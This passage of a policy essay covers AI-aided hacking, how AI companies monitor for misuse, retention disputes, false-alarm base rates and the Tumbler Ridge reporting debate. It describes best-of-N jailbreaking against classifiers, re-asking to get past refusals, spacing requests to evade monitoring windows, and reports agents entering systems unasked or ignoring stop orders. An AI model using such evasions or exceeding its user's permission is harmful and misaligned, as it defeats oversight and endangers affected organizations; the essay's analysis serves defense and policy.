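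During the Mexican campaign, the attacker got into the office network of the water utility that serves the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, reports that the attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. But Claude identified a server connecting the office network to the utility's control systems as an important target. It read the manufacturer's documentation, drew up a list of likely passwords and tried them automatically. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

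The case shows that a model can direct a user toward dangerous equipment the user had no interest in, and that a decent password was enough to stop the attempt. Dragos says it has not seen attackers use AI to disrupt infrastructure, and that current models add nothing new to what attackers can do to industrial systems. This is reassuring because Dragos would profit from alarm. But its investigation covers models from the winter of 2025–26, before any model had completed Cooling Tower. An attacker with full control of a water plant would still have to do something harmful before the operators noticed and shut it down.

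Stealing weapons information would kill people only indirectly, because the thief would still have to build the weapon. Hackers are interested in military technology. A Russian-linked group in Anthropic's report used AI throughout its operations, stole the complete software kit for a drone's vision system and spent days working out how it was built. The targets of the 2025 espionage campaign included chemical manufacturers, although Anthropic doesn't say that the hackers got into any. There is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to steal the design of a weapon of mass destruction.

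The last route is theft of an AI model's files. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model. More than a dozen approaches failed, and there is no sign that he came near the model's weights. Still, the attempt shows that criminals already consider unreleased models worth stealing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without anyone asking them to, which suggests that AI companies are not especially hard to break into.

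The evidence is much stronger for a cyberattack killing dozens of people than thousands, and almost none of it supports millions. The weapons and model routes could lead to far more deaths, but only if someone then carried out a second, harder attack.

### Attack and defense

Defenders have some advantages besides the chance to look for flaws first, as the partners in Project Glasswing did. They have the source code, which attackers often lack, and one repair can protect everyone who uses a program. A fixed flaw stays fixed, so a well-maintained program could become steadily harder to attack.

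But a repair helps only people who install it. Microsoft fixed a serious Windows flaw in March 2017. WannaCry ransomware used that flaw in May, disrupting British hospitals, and NotPetya used it again in June. A published fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what was wrong. Mythos Preview could write exploits for known flaws on its own, which shortens the time defenders have to install fixes.

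AI can help both attackers and defenders and still leave defenders worse off. Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a published fix into a working attack, and a hospital needs 30 days to install the fix. The hospital is exposed for 10 days. If AI halves the hospital's time to 15 days and cuts the attackers' time to 1 day, the hospital is exposed for 14 days. This supports Haigh's advice to fix flaws within hours instead of days, but many organizations can't do that. A hospital may have a scanner that runs on software its maker no longer updates, and Haigh suggests taking such systems offline.

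Detection has a similar problem. Security products recognize malicious software partly by its features, so attackers have had to write new tools whenever defenders learned to spot the old ones. The Russian-linked group had AI agents check whether security products were detecting its software and rebuild it until it went undetected. Attackers now lose much less work each time defenders catch a tool.

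Attackers can also avoid Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards by waiting for open-weight models to catch up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best open-weight models in mid-2026 matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but AISI got around this by asking again a few times. V4-Pro cost about $1.19 to run on a full simulated network, compared with roughly $85 for Anthropic's Opus models, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

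If that gap held, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would have been due between August and November 2026, and one as good as Astra between January and April 2027. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview made. AISI and its US counterpart jointly found that Kimi K3, a more recent Chinese model, trailed the leading American closed models. The dates are therefore more a guide to when defenders should have finished their repairs than a forecast.

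Safeguards on closed models can also slow defenders down. OpenAI expected Astra's protections to hinder users more than it would like, including people doing legitimate security work. A security engineer who can't get an answer may face an attacker whose downloaded model never refuses. This disadvantage is the best argument for programs that give vetted defenders fuller access.

Attackers and defenders probably won't benefit equally from AI. The companies behind browsers, operating systems and cloud services may well gain more than attackers do, because they have the best models, skilled staff and the ability to update their customers' software remotely. A small water utility or a rural hospital has none of these advantages. An attack is also most likely to kill someone at places like these, which is a reason to worry even if the average computer becomes safer.

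### What would show which side is gaining

The numbers that get the most attention are poor measures of the balance between attack and defense. The number of flaws AI has found doesn't show how many people have fixed them, and the share of an attack that AI carried out doesn't show whether the attack did more damage. A company may also disclose more cases than last year because it looked harder for them.

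A better measure compares how soon attackers first exploit a flaw after its fix is released with how long hospitals, utilities and small firms take to install the fix. If the first time falls faster than the second, attackers are gaining. Another measure is the share of attempted break-ins that succeed. The French-speaking activist got into a third of his targets, but nobody has a comparable figure for similar attackers without AI. Insurers and police could supply one by publishing data on attempted break-ins as well as losses.

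Tests against human defenders would help too. AISI has said it plans to add active monitoring and real-time response to its ranges. If Astra or its successors still took over the network against a competent team, the main remaining reason to find the Zero Energy result reassuring would be gone. If the team usually caught them in the first few hours, organizations would know that money is better spent on people who watch the network than on trying to fix every flaw.

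The clearest evidence would be a change in the kind of harm. Up to August 2026, the hackers Anthropic caught were mostly stealing data, and they used models weaker than its best. If attackers with a model comparable to its best start shutting down hospitals or utilities, and victims take longer to recover than they did from earlier attacks, defenders will be worse off than before. If open models reach Mythos Preview's level and losses stay about the same, the months of early access probably worked.

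## How companies look for misuse and what they keep

A developer can test its own model for misbehavior without reading anyone's private messages. But a person's intention to cause harm shows mostly in what they write, so to find it a company has to examine its customers' conversations, even though nearly all of those customers have done nothing wrong.

A user's intention may also show only across several conversations. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation about remote access or what security tools can detect. A security engineer might ask either question, but together they could be preparation for a break-in.

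Checking for loss of control raises the same privacy question to a smaller degree. When a model works as an agent for a customer, a reviewer has to see the customer's instructions to tell whether the model exceeded them. But the reviewer has to judge only what the model did, not the customer.

### From one message to a ban

Detection starts with a classifier, software that checks each exchange in real time. Some businesses have a zero data retention agreement, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing them. Even under these agreements, Anthropic keeps the classifier's results so that it can enforce its rules, and OpenAI keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, because US law requires it to report them.

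A classifier that checks each exchange separately is easy to get past with repeated attempts. In best-of-N jailbreaking, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each variation has a 1 in 500 chance of working. After 500 tries, the chance that at least one has worked is about 63%. Only a company that had kept the requests could see that the same person had made the same request 500 times.

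So companies also store conversations for a while. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day period for the models that the company considers most open to dangerous misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of these, all versions of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's standard logs for spotting abuse by business users can also hold content for up to 30 days, according to Arkolith's *OpenAI Keeps Zero Data Retention for Frontier Models*. The stored data includes whatever people typed, such as source code or a patient's history. By default, no one at Anthropic can read the business data it stores under its 30-day rule, and the company deletes that data automatically unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Storage still adds a risk, because thieves can steal stored conversations and courts can demand them.

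Software then compares the stored conversations to find patterns of misuse across many conversations or accounts, which is called cross-session monitoring. This can help detect stolen access keys. A thief's requests with an engineer's key look ordinary one by one, but a key used for months on payroll software stands out when it is suddenly used to probe strangers' servers. Sholto Douglas, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, wrote in a post quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, that unusual activity is much easier to detect over hours or days. The same comparison also exposes more about innocent users, since a month of someone's questions can reveal an illness or a planned merger that no single question would.

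The storage period limits what the comparison can find. If a company deletes everything after 30 days, it will never have two questions on file at once from an attacker who asks one every five weeks. Few attackers are that patient, though. The break-ins at Mexican government agencies lasted about seven weeks but involved thousands of commands, so any month of them would have shown a pattern. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argues only for storage over "a meaningful period of time" and never explains why that should be 30 days.

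When the software flags something, a person may look at it. For ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers assess the flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and any relevant behavior over time, because automated systems can miss intent or nuance. To clear a novelist who asked how a character might poison someone, a reviewer has to read much of what the novelist wrote. Anthropic's rule for business data allows a small set of approved reviewers to read flagged content, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. Flagged conversations can also stay on file after the 30 days.

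The last step is a ban. OpenAI says it may also disable the user's other accounts and try to stop him from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In the most serious cases, the company notifies the police. To recognize a banned user who comes back, a company presumably has to keep some information about him long after deleting his conversations. Recognizing returning users is hard to do well without checking identities, as the platform operator's quick return in the chikungunya case showed.

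### The dispute over 30 days

Until June 2026, businesses could use Anthropic's best models under zero-retention agreements. On June 9, the company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and required 30-day data retention for both, wherever customers bought them. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The rule affected only organizations with zero-retention agreements, many of them in regulated industries such as banking and health care.

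Many companies couldn't accept the data retention requirement. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft and other companies restricted their internal use of the models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that businesses generally understood the security argument, but that they had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts whenever another company held their sensitive data. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, which their own staff are cleared to read and Anthropic's are not. Help Net Security concludes that the companies objected only to who would do the review.

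In a risk report published in August, which Axios quotes, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". It kept the rule anyway, calling it essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests.

OpenAI, its main competitor, did not follow. On August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing and said it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system in which customers store their own prompts and answers on infrastructure they control. OpenAI's automated systems examine these for patterns across related exchanges. If they find one, OpenAI receives a signal with the problem's category and severity but none of the text. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate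 with its own records. OpenAI can act on the signal alone, for instance by cutting off access, and a customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can choose to send it the conversation.

OpenAI also planned a version in which it stores the material itself, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. According to its current developer documentation, however, OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers for particular models after giving written notice. It would then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which its staff could not review unless the law required it.

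The day after OpenAI's preview, Douglas confirmed that Anthropic was building something similar and said the two companies had arrived at the same solution. Anthropic announced it on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep their conversations in their own cloud accounts under their own encryption keys, and the cloud service runs Anthropic's software to scan them. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* adds details from Jon Turow, who heads safeguards for the company's most advanced models. Customers must still keep the data for 30 days. The software makes occasional 15-minute scans, and when it finds something, the customer receives an alert with details of the conversations. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't see the conversations.

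| | Anthropic's rule from June | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic, or a cloud provider such as Amazon | The customer, or OpenAI under the customer's keys | The customer, if it chooses to |
| What the AI company receives when something is flagged | The conversation itself, for approved reviewers | Category and severity | An alert without the conversation |
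| Who reads the flagged conversation | Anthropic's reviewers | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |

Both systems have since launched, at least in part. A Russian news report, *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), says the rollout of Private Safety Processing began in September. OpenAI's documentation refers customers to an appendix of the white paper it promised for that month, so the paper is also out. Anthropic released its system as a public beta in the week of November 23. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) reports that the beta covers customers who buy directly from Anthropic or through Amazon and Google, and that Microsoft's service will follow.

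Meanwhile, Anthropic had allowed customers who couldn't wait to use Fable 5 and its successors with zero retention. This is hard to reconcile with what it had said in August, because for nearly three months some customers could use its best public models without the stored record it had called essential. Anthropic may have judged the risk to be low, since it picked the eligible organizations, limited them to their own internal applications, kept its real-time classifiers running and could withdraw the offer. But if zero retention was safe enough for these customers in September, it is unclear why the June rule had no exception for them.

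Commercial interest explains some of this. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* notes that Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public, and it launched the new system four days after those shares began trading. OpenAI was preparing for its own stock market listing, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse*, and had a strong incentive to tell Anthropic's unhappy customers that retention was unnecessary. The June rule is the best evidence that anyone in this dispute put safety first, because Anthropic lost business over it and knew that it would.

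### What remains unproved

Nobody outside the companies can yet say how well the new systems work. Neither company's announcement gives figures for how much misuse its system catches. In September Anthropic said that its software would analyze a "rolling window" of traffic but did not give the window's length. An attacker who knew the length could space out requests to avoid detection. The Indian Express noted in August that OpenAI had said little about how it would handle false alarms.

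Sending the alert to the customer works well when the customer is the victim, because the victim has the most reason to act on it. A bank wants to know if a thief has one of its access keys or if an employee is using the model to steal. It also wants to know if its own agents misbehave, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems both look for that. Help Net Security says Anthropic's can catch an agent that exploits software flaws to get into databases its user never meant it to enter. One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that keeps going after the user has told it to stop.

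This arrangement works badly when the customer is the bad actor, because the alert warns him. The provider can still ban him, but it has to decide with much less information. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic could read the application and see who would do the work. A signal consisting only of "biology" and a severity score would look the same for a vaccine laboratory. The public could also lose information, because Anthropic's misuse reports, which supply much of the evidence about AI-aided hacking, seem to depend on its staff being able to examine what users did. Those reports may contain less if more business traffic moves into storage that Anthropic can't read.

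Customer-held storage would also make it harder to catch attackers who spread their work over several victims' accounts. The French-speaking activist who broke into political parties and media outlets used keys stolen from Anthropic's customers. If those companies held their own data, each would have records of only part of his campaign. The provider would have to connect the parts from alerts alone, and only if each part looked bad enough to trigger one.

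The new arrangement also assumes a customer who can investigate. Anthropic designed its system with more than 100 organizations, including the largest US banks, which have security teams. Help Net Security warns that customers now own the alert queue and have to staff it. A small clinic might leave an alert unread over a long weekend. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made a related point about OpenAI's system in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), a Chinese trade report. Gogia said zero retention moves the burden of investigating to the customer without removing it.

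Gogia thinks the design is workable but hard to verify. Detecting behavior over time requires storing something, so "zero" retention means that someone other than the provider holds the conversations. Customers have to trust that nothing else leaks out. Willing suggests they ask whether the provider keeps metadata or safety signals and which countries' laws apply to the servers. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on such systems, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the open challenges. After each update, customers have to check the scanning software again.

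Storage rules don't cover the time when a model is answering a prompt, and the provider's computers normally have to work on the prompt in readable form. OpenAI is testing a remedy called Private Inference. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) describes it as processing prompts inside isolated hardware whose security outsiders can verify. In theory, even OpenAI's engineers couldn't read a query while the model was working on it. Sam Altman announced the test on November 25, with a small group of business customers and no date for a wider release. If it works, customers will have more than OpenAI's promise to rely on, though the guarantee will be only as good as the hardware.

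### What ordinary users get

None of this applies to people who use ChatGPT or Claude at home. OpenAI's zero retention doesn't cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans, and PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's June rule still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprises. A company can now have its own staff review its flagged documents instead of outsiders, but if a consumer's ChatGPT conversation about a violent fantasy is reviewed, someone working for OpenAI reads it.

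Companies also use consumers' chats for purposes unrelated to misuse. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025) describes a study of 28 privacy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies used consumers' chats to train their models by default, though some let users opt out. Some kept the chats indefinitely, and some let people read transcripts for training. Jennifer King, who led the study, gives the example of a user who asks for heart-friendly recipes. A company could infer that the user is in poor health, and the user might start to see ads for medicine.

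The details vary by company and setting. When a consumer deletes a conversation with Claude, Anthropic removes it from storage within 30 days. If he has allowed the company to train on his chats, it may keep them for up to five years in a form that doesn't identify him. ChatGPT's Locked Chats feature puts conversations behind a four-digit code. The Geek's *OpenAI добавила защиту личных переписок в ChatGPT*, a Russian report, explains that this guards against someone who borrows the phone. It doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the chats or whether it trains on them.

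Businesses got better terms mainly because they could refuse to buy. They have lawyers and regulators behind them, and a bank's contract is worth far more than a consumer subscription. But there is also a safety reason for treating businesses and consumers differently. A bank is a known organization with a security team that can investigate an alert. A consumer account may belong to anyone, and sending the alert to its owner would warn the person under suspicion, so nobody will review the account if the provider doesn't.

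Cross-session monitoring justifies storing consumers' chats for a limited time and reading the flagged ones, but it doesn't require training on chats or keeping them for years. King and her colleagues recommend that companies train on chats only if users opt in and filter out personal information by default. A company could do both without weakening its search for bad actors. It could also give consumers the protections that Anthropic wrote into its June rule for businesses, such as automatic deletion after 30 days and a record of every time an employee opens a conversation.

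Even the business protections are for the organization and don't always cover the person typing. Under both new systems, when an employee's prompts set off an alert, the person who reads them may be someone at their own company. Companies have long monitored their staff for theft and leaks, so this may not be new to a bank trader, but it matters more to an employee who has asked the office chatbot about a medical problem or a dispute with his manager.

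## False alarms, police reports and the limits of watching users

People planning mass harm are extremely rare, so when a company searches conversations for them, most of the users it flags will be innocent, even if the search is very accurate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them are plotting a massacre. The company's detector catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 plotters and about a million innocent people, so a flagged user has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being a plotter. Nearly all the flags are wrong despite the detector's accuracy, because there are ten million innocent users for every plotter.

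Even if a better detector raised a tenth as many false alarms, the company would still have 100,000 innocent people on its list and at most 99 plotters. Making a detector stricter also usually means missing more plotters.

A second check helps much more. Suppose reviewers read every flagged conversation, recognize 90% of the plotters and wrongly keep 1% of the innocent people. Investigators then look more closely at the people who remain, with the same success and error rates.

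| Stage (invented numbers) | Plotters remaining | Innocent people remaining | Chance that a given person is a plotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the detector | 99 | 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| After human review | 89 | 10,000 | 1 in 113 |
| After investigation | 80 | 100 | 4 in 9 |

The company now has a list it could reasonably act on, but it has missed 20 of the 100 plotters, compared with 1 if it had acted on every alert. The table also assumes that each check's mistakes are independent of the others'. But a thriller writer's outline that the software wrongly flagged may mislead the reviewer too, because it reads like a plan. If the investigators could clear only half of the 10,000, they would be left with 80 plotters among 5,000 innocent people, so about 1 in 64 people on the list would be a plotter.

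OpenAI's process works roughly this way. After the first human review, OpenAI sends cases that show signs of serious harm to a deeper investigation that uses structured criteria, and mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones. It notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible" risk to others. It doesn't disclose the error rate of each stage, so outsiders can't fill in the table with real numbers.

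Reading a million flagged conversations at ten minutes each would take about 170,000 hours, or a year's work for some 80 people. A large AI company could afford that. The greater harm would be to the privacy of the million users whose conversations a stranger had read, most of whom would probably never find out.

The errors would also fall unevenly, because novelists, biologists and security researchers ask alarming questions as part of their work. If a detector wrongly flagged one message in a thousand at random, a virologist who sent 20 messages every working day would set it off about five times a year. In practice she would set it off more often, because her messages would look more suspicious than most. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A blocked answer is a nuisance, a ban can take away a tool someone uses for work, and a police visit can be frightening or worse.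 So it makes sense to demand much stronger evidence before calling the police than before blocking an answer. OpenAI applied a higher standard of this kind in a 2025 case, and eight people later died.

### Tumbler Ridge

Jesse Van Rootselaar, the shooter in Tumbler Ridge, a remote British Columbia town of about 2,700 people, had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account in June 2025. About a dozen employees debated whether to call the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Castanet's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity raised alarm bells at OpenAI*. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company.

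OpenAI's rule was to contact the police only about an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it kept the threshold high because overreacting can distress a young person and their family, for example if officers turn up unannounced.

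On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the attack.

In a letter to the Canadian government later that month, OpenAI said it had made its criteria more flexible because someone may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date to ChatGPT. It said it would refer the banned account to police under the new rules. OpenAI also disclosed in the letter that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account after the ban, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. A ban does less to protect the public if the person can open a new account.

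British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California federal court on September 21. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the province alleges reviewers who read the chats judged the risk credible and recommended telling the authorities, but OpenAI's leaders refused. If that is true, the detector and the human review both worked, and the failure was the leaders' decision not to report. The allegations have not been proven. Altman has apologized for not alerting the police.

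The lawsuit also claims that one phone call could have prevented the killings. That may be true, but the police had already visited the household several times over mental health concerns. A report from OpenAI might have made them take her more seriously, or they might have filed it without acting on it.

Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI applied its threshold badly, because they haven't seen the messages. OpenAI gave them to the RCMP but refused to show them to provincial officials. It is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents about the case, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

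This was not catastrophic misuse. Eight deaths fall far short of even California's definition, and there is no public evidence that ChatGPT gave Van Rootselaar an ability she lacked. The province alleges that ChatGPT reinforced her violent ideas, a serious charge that has little to do with uplift.

Arguments about catastrophic misuse mostly concern attacks that haven't happened. In this case there were named victims, and a company had spotted the attacker months earlier, discussed what to do and kept the information to itself. The case still led politicians and the press to discuss monitoring mainly as a question of when to call the police.

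That framing suits a shooting better than a biological weapon. Someone who spends eight months learning to grow a pathogen may pose no "imminent" danger until the last week, and OpenAI's revised criteria still use that word. The case also shows only one dangerous person from the table. Judging whether the old threshold was unreasonable would require knowing how many other users wrote similar things in 2025 and never hurt anyone. The government asked for something close to this in March. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that AI minister Evan Solomon wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year for possible referral to the RCMP.

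### Whether companies should have to tell the police

Solomon said that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake." The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation if OpenAI didn't change its practices quickly, and British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called for national rules on when AI companies must contact the police. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, argues in Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* that companies can't be left to regulate themselves. Survivors and witnesses have also brought dozens of lawsuits.

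The best argument for telling the police is that Van Rootselaar's messages were no longer private. OpenAI's software had scanned them, its staff had read them, and its privacy policy allowed it to share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. Not telling the police at that point did little for Van Rootselaar's privacy and left the decision to a company that was not publicly accountable for it.

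Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, disagrees. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, he accepts that with hindsight a report would have been better than a ban, but thinks people should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. He warns that forcing companies to report more would encourage them to watch their users more closely, and that users could face police investigations over things they wrote in private. He also doubts that such a rule would stop at chatbots. Technology companies also handle emails, text messages and stored documents, and in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* he says he sees no significant difference between monitoring those and monitoring a chat.

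BetaKit also quotes Mike Zajko, a sociologist at the University of British Columbia, who says the police lack the expertise to evaluate much of what people tell a chatbot, including messages from people with mental health problems. He warns that laws written in response to a horrific crime may not prevent the next one. Another critic BetaKit quotes, Sharon Polsky, president of the Privacy and Access Council of Canada, asks how far private companies should have to work on behalf of the state.

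Geist would first have companies publish their standards for banning users and reporting them to the police, along with the number of people they report each year. If the public found the standards too strict, the government could then write uniform ones.

The two sides disagree more in principle than they need to in practice, because much depends on when a duty to report would begin. In the invented example, a law that made the company report everyone still flagged after human review would send the police reports on 10,000 innocent people and 89 plotters. If the duty began only after the investigation, the police would receive a manageable list of 100 innocent people and 80 plotters. Geist's objection is very strong against the first rule but rather weak against the second.

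But penalties could turn the second rule into the first. A company that can lose a lawsuit over a missed killer, but pays nothing for a mistaken report, will tend to report whenever it is unsure. A duty that applies only to what a company knows also gives the company a reason to know less. A nervous company might decide it is safest to stop having people read flagged conversations, which would remove the step that clears most innocent users.

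### Canada's Bill C-34

The government introduced Bill C-34 on June 10, 2026. It mostly concerns social media and children but also covers chatbots. It doesn't include the reporting duty that ministers had seemed to threaten.

Parliament of Canada's *Safe Social Media Act* (2026) would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, which would have to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This is broader than OpenAI's test because the danger need not be imminent, but it would only be guidance. Each company would also have to publish a safety plan that sets out its criteria for contacting the police, "if any", and the number of times it did so, which is close to what Geist asked for. Legal 500's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill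 C-34)* likewise describes this as a duty to disclose policies and figures, not to report incidents.

The commission could go further later, because chatbot companies would have to follow any regulations it makes about users who express an intention to kill or seriously injure someone. Nothing obvious in the wording stops a future regulation from requiring companies to call the police.

When a user expresses such an intention, or talks of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot would have to end the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. It is unclear whether this would have applied in June 2025, because Van Rootselaar described violent scenarios, and only OpenAI and the RCMP know whether she said she meant to act on them.

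The bill also states that it does not require companies to search proactively for harmful content. This protects privacy but leaves the incentive to avoid looking for such content, while fines create the opposite incentive. According to Mondaq's *Canada Moves To Regulate Online Safety*, companies that break the rules could pay up to $10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and up to $20 million or 5% for offenses. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which is critical of the bill, raises the concern that the "crisis intervention services" could include the police. Global News' *Liberals open to amending digital safety bill, minister says* reports that the Canadian Civil Liberties Association fears companies will suppress lawful speech to avoid fines.

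Most of the witnesses who want the bill passed quickly are worried about harm to children. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a Toronto pediatrician, told the House of Commons heritage committee that chatbots have given children detailed advice on swallowing large numbers of pills, according to CityNews' *Experts cite child suicide, trafficking* (2026). Child suicide and sexual exploitation are the strongest reasons for the bill, and the rules on police reports are a small part of it.

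The bill was still at that committee on December 5, 2026, with one day of testimony left and amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments pass. The bill must then pass the rest of the House and the Senate, and the government expects to need 18 months to set up the regulator. Canadian companies will probably not face binding rules before 2028.

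### American and European rules

US federal law allows but doesn't require a communications provider to give messages to the authorities if it believes in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. Providers must report child sexual abuse material that they find, but the statute doesn't require them to search for it. California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, such as a theft of model weights that leads to injury. Finding a suspicious user would not by itself require a report under that law, which covers things that have gone wrong with a model.

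The European Union comes closest to a general duty to report. Under its Digital Services Act, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. The law was written for services that store what users post, and it is not settled how far it covers private conversations with a chatbot. The act also forbids governments from imposing a general obligation to monitor users.

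Under the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, an organization may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (a principle called data minimization) and may keep the data only as long as that purpose requires. This doesn't rule out storing conversations to look for misuse, but the company has to explain why it needs to keep them for, say, 30 days instead of ten.

### Vetting some users instead of watching everyone

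A company can avoid much of the false-alarm problem through trusted access, which means giving its most dangerous capabilities only to people it has vetted. Applicants might have to prove their identity, name their employer and explain why they need help with, say, toxins or software exploits. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used versions of this for hacking capabilities.

Limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted users helps because the company no longer has to find the plotter among a billion people before he gets dangerous help. If 100,000 people passed the vetting and the company watched them with the same detector, it would wrongly flag about 100 of them, compared with a million of the general public. It would already know who they were and where they worked, so an investigator could clear many of them with a phone call. Everyone else loses some capabilities but can have more privacy,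 since the company has less need to read a conversation about anthrax if the model wouldn't have given useful help anyway.

Vetting also selects for people with something to lose. If Amodei is right that skill and the wish to kill rarely go together, established professionals are a fairly safe group, though not a perfectly safe one. Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters, would have passed almost any check. Someone other than the vetted person may also be using the account. Thieves already use stolen access keys, and the chikungunya application reached Claude through a platform that served dozens of scientists.

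The main drawback of identity checks is that users lose their anonymity. The checks also quickly spread beyond the people they are meant for. Under Bill C-34's age limit for social media, users close to 16 would have to show photo ID or have their faces scanned, including some who are over the limit. The bill requires companies to destroy that information once they have checked someone's age. A trusted access program can't easily do the same, because it needs to trace misuse back to a person. It has to keep a list of names, perhaps for years, and a list of everyone working on dangerous pathogens would be a target for theft.

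Vetting users also harms open research. A professor at a famous university can prove who she is much more easily than a graduate student in Nairobi or an amateur who looks for software flaws at weekends, and much good security work comes from amateurs. Other scientists can't repeat an experiment if they can't get access to the model it used. The company also chooses who gets access, so it could turn away a researcher who has embarrassed it. Having an independent body do the vetting would reduce this last problem but not the others.

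Trusted access would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge. Van Rootselaar needed no special capability to attack a school, and nobody proposes vetting people before they can talk to a chatbot about guns. To detect ordinary violence in advance, a company can only monitor what users say, and it will make mistakes.

### Models that nobody can watch

Monitoring users works only when their conversations pass through a company's computers. Someone who runs an open-weight model on his own machine has no account to flag or ban. Bill C-34 wouldn't cover him either, because it defines a chatbot service as one that communicates over the internet and is open to the public. A company that offers the same model through its own website could still monitor its users, and the bill would cover it if it had enough of them.

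Monitoring may therefore push people toward these models, and the first to switch may well be harmless. A lawyer with a client's confession or a novelist tired of warnings has a good reason to prefer a model that nobody else can see. This privacy is a real benefit of open models, and giving it to such people does not make the public less safe. But plotters have the same reason to switch. If 60 of the 100 in the example moved to open models, the detector would catch about 40, less than half as many as before, and would still wrongly flag nearly a million people.

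How much open models undermine monitoring depends on the attacker and on the date. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only some months, so a company that guards a new and dangerous ability delays wider access to it by roughly that long. The delay is useful mainly if people use it to repair software or stock vaccines. After that, the monitored model is no longer the only source of the ability, although it may still be the easiest to use.

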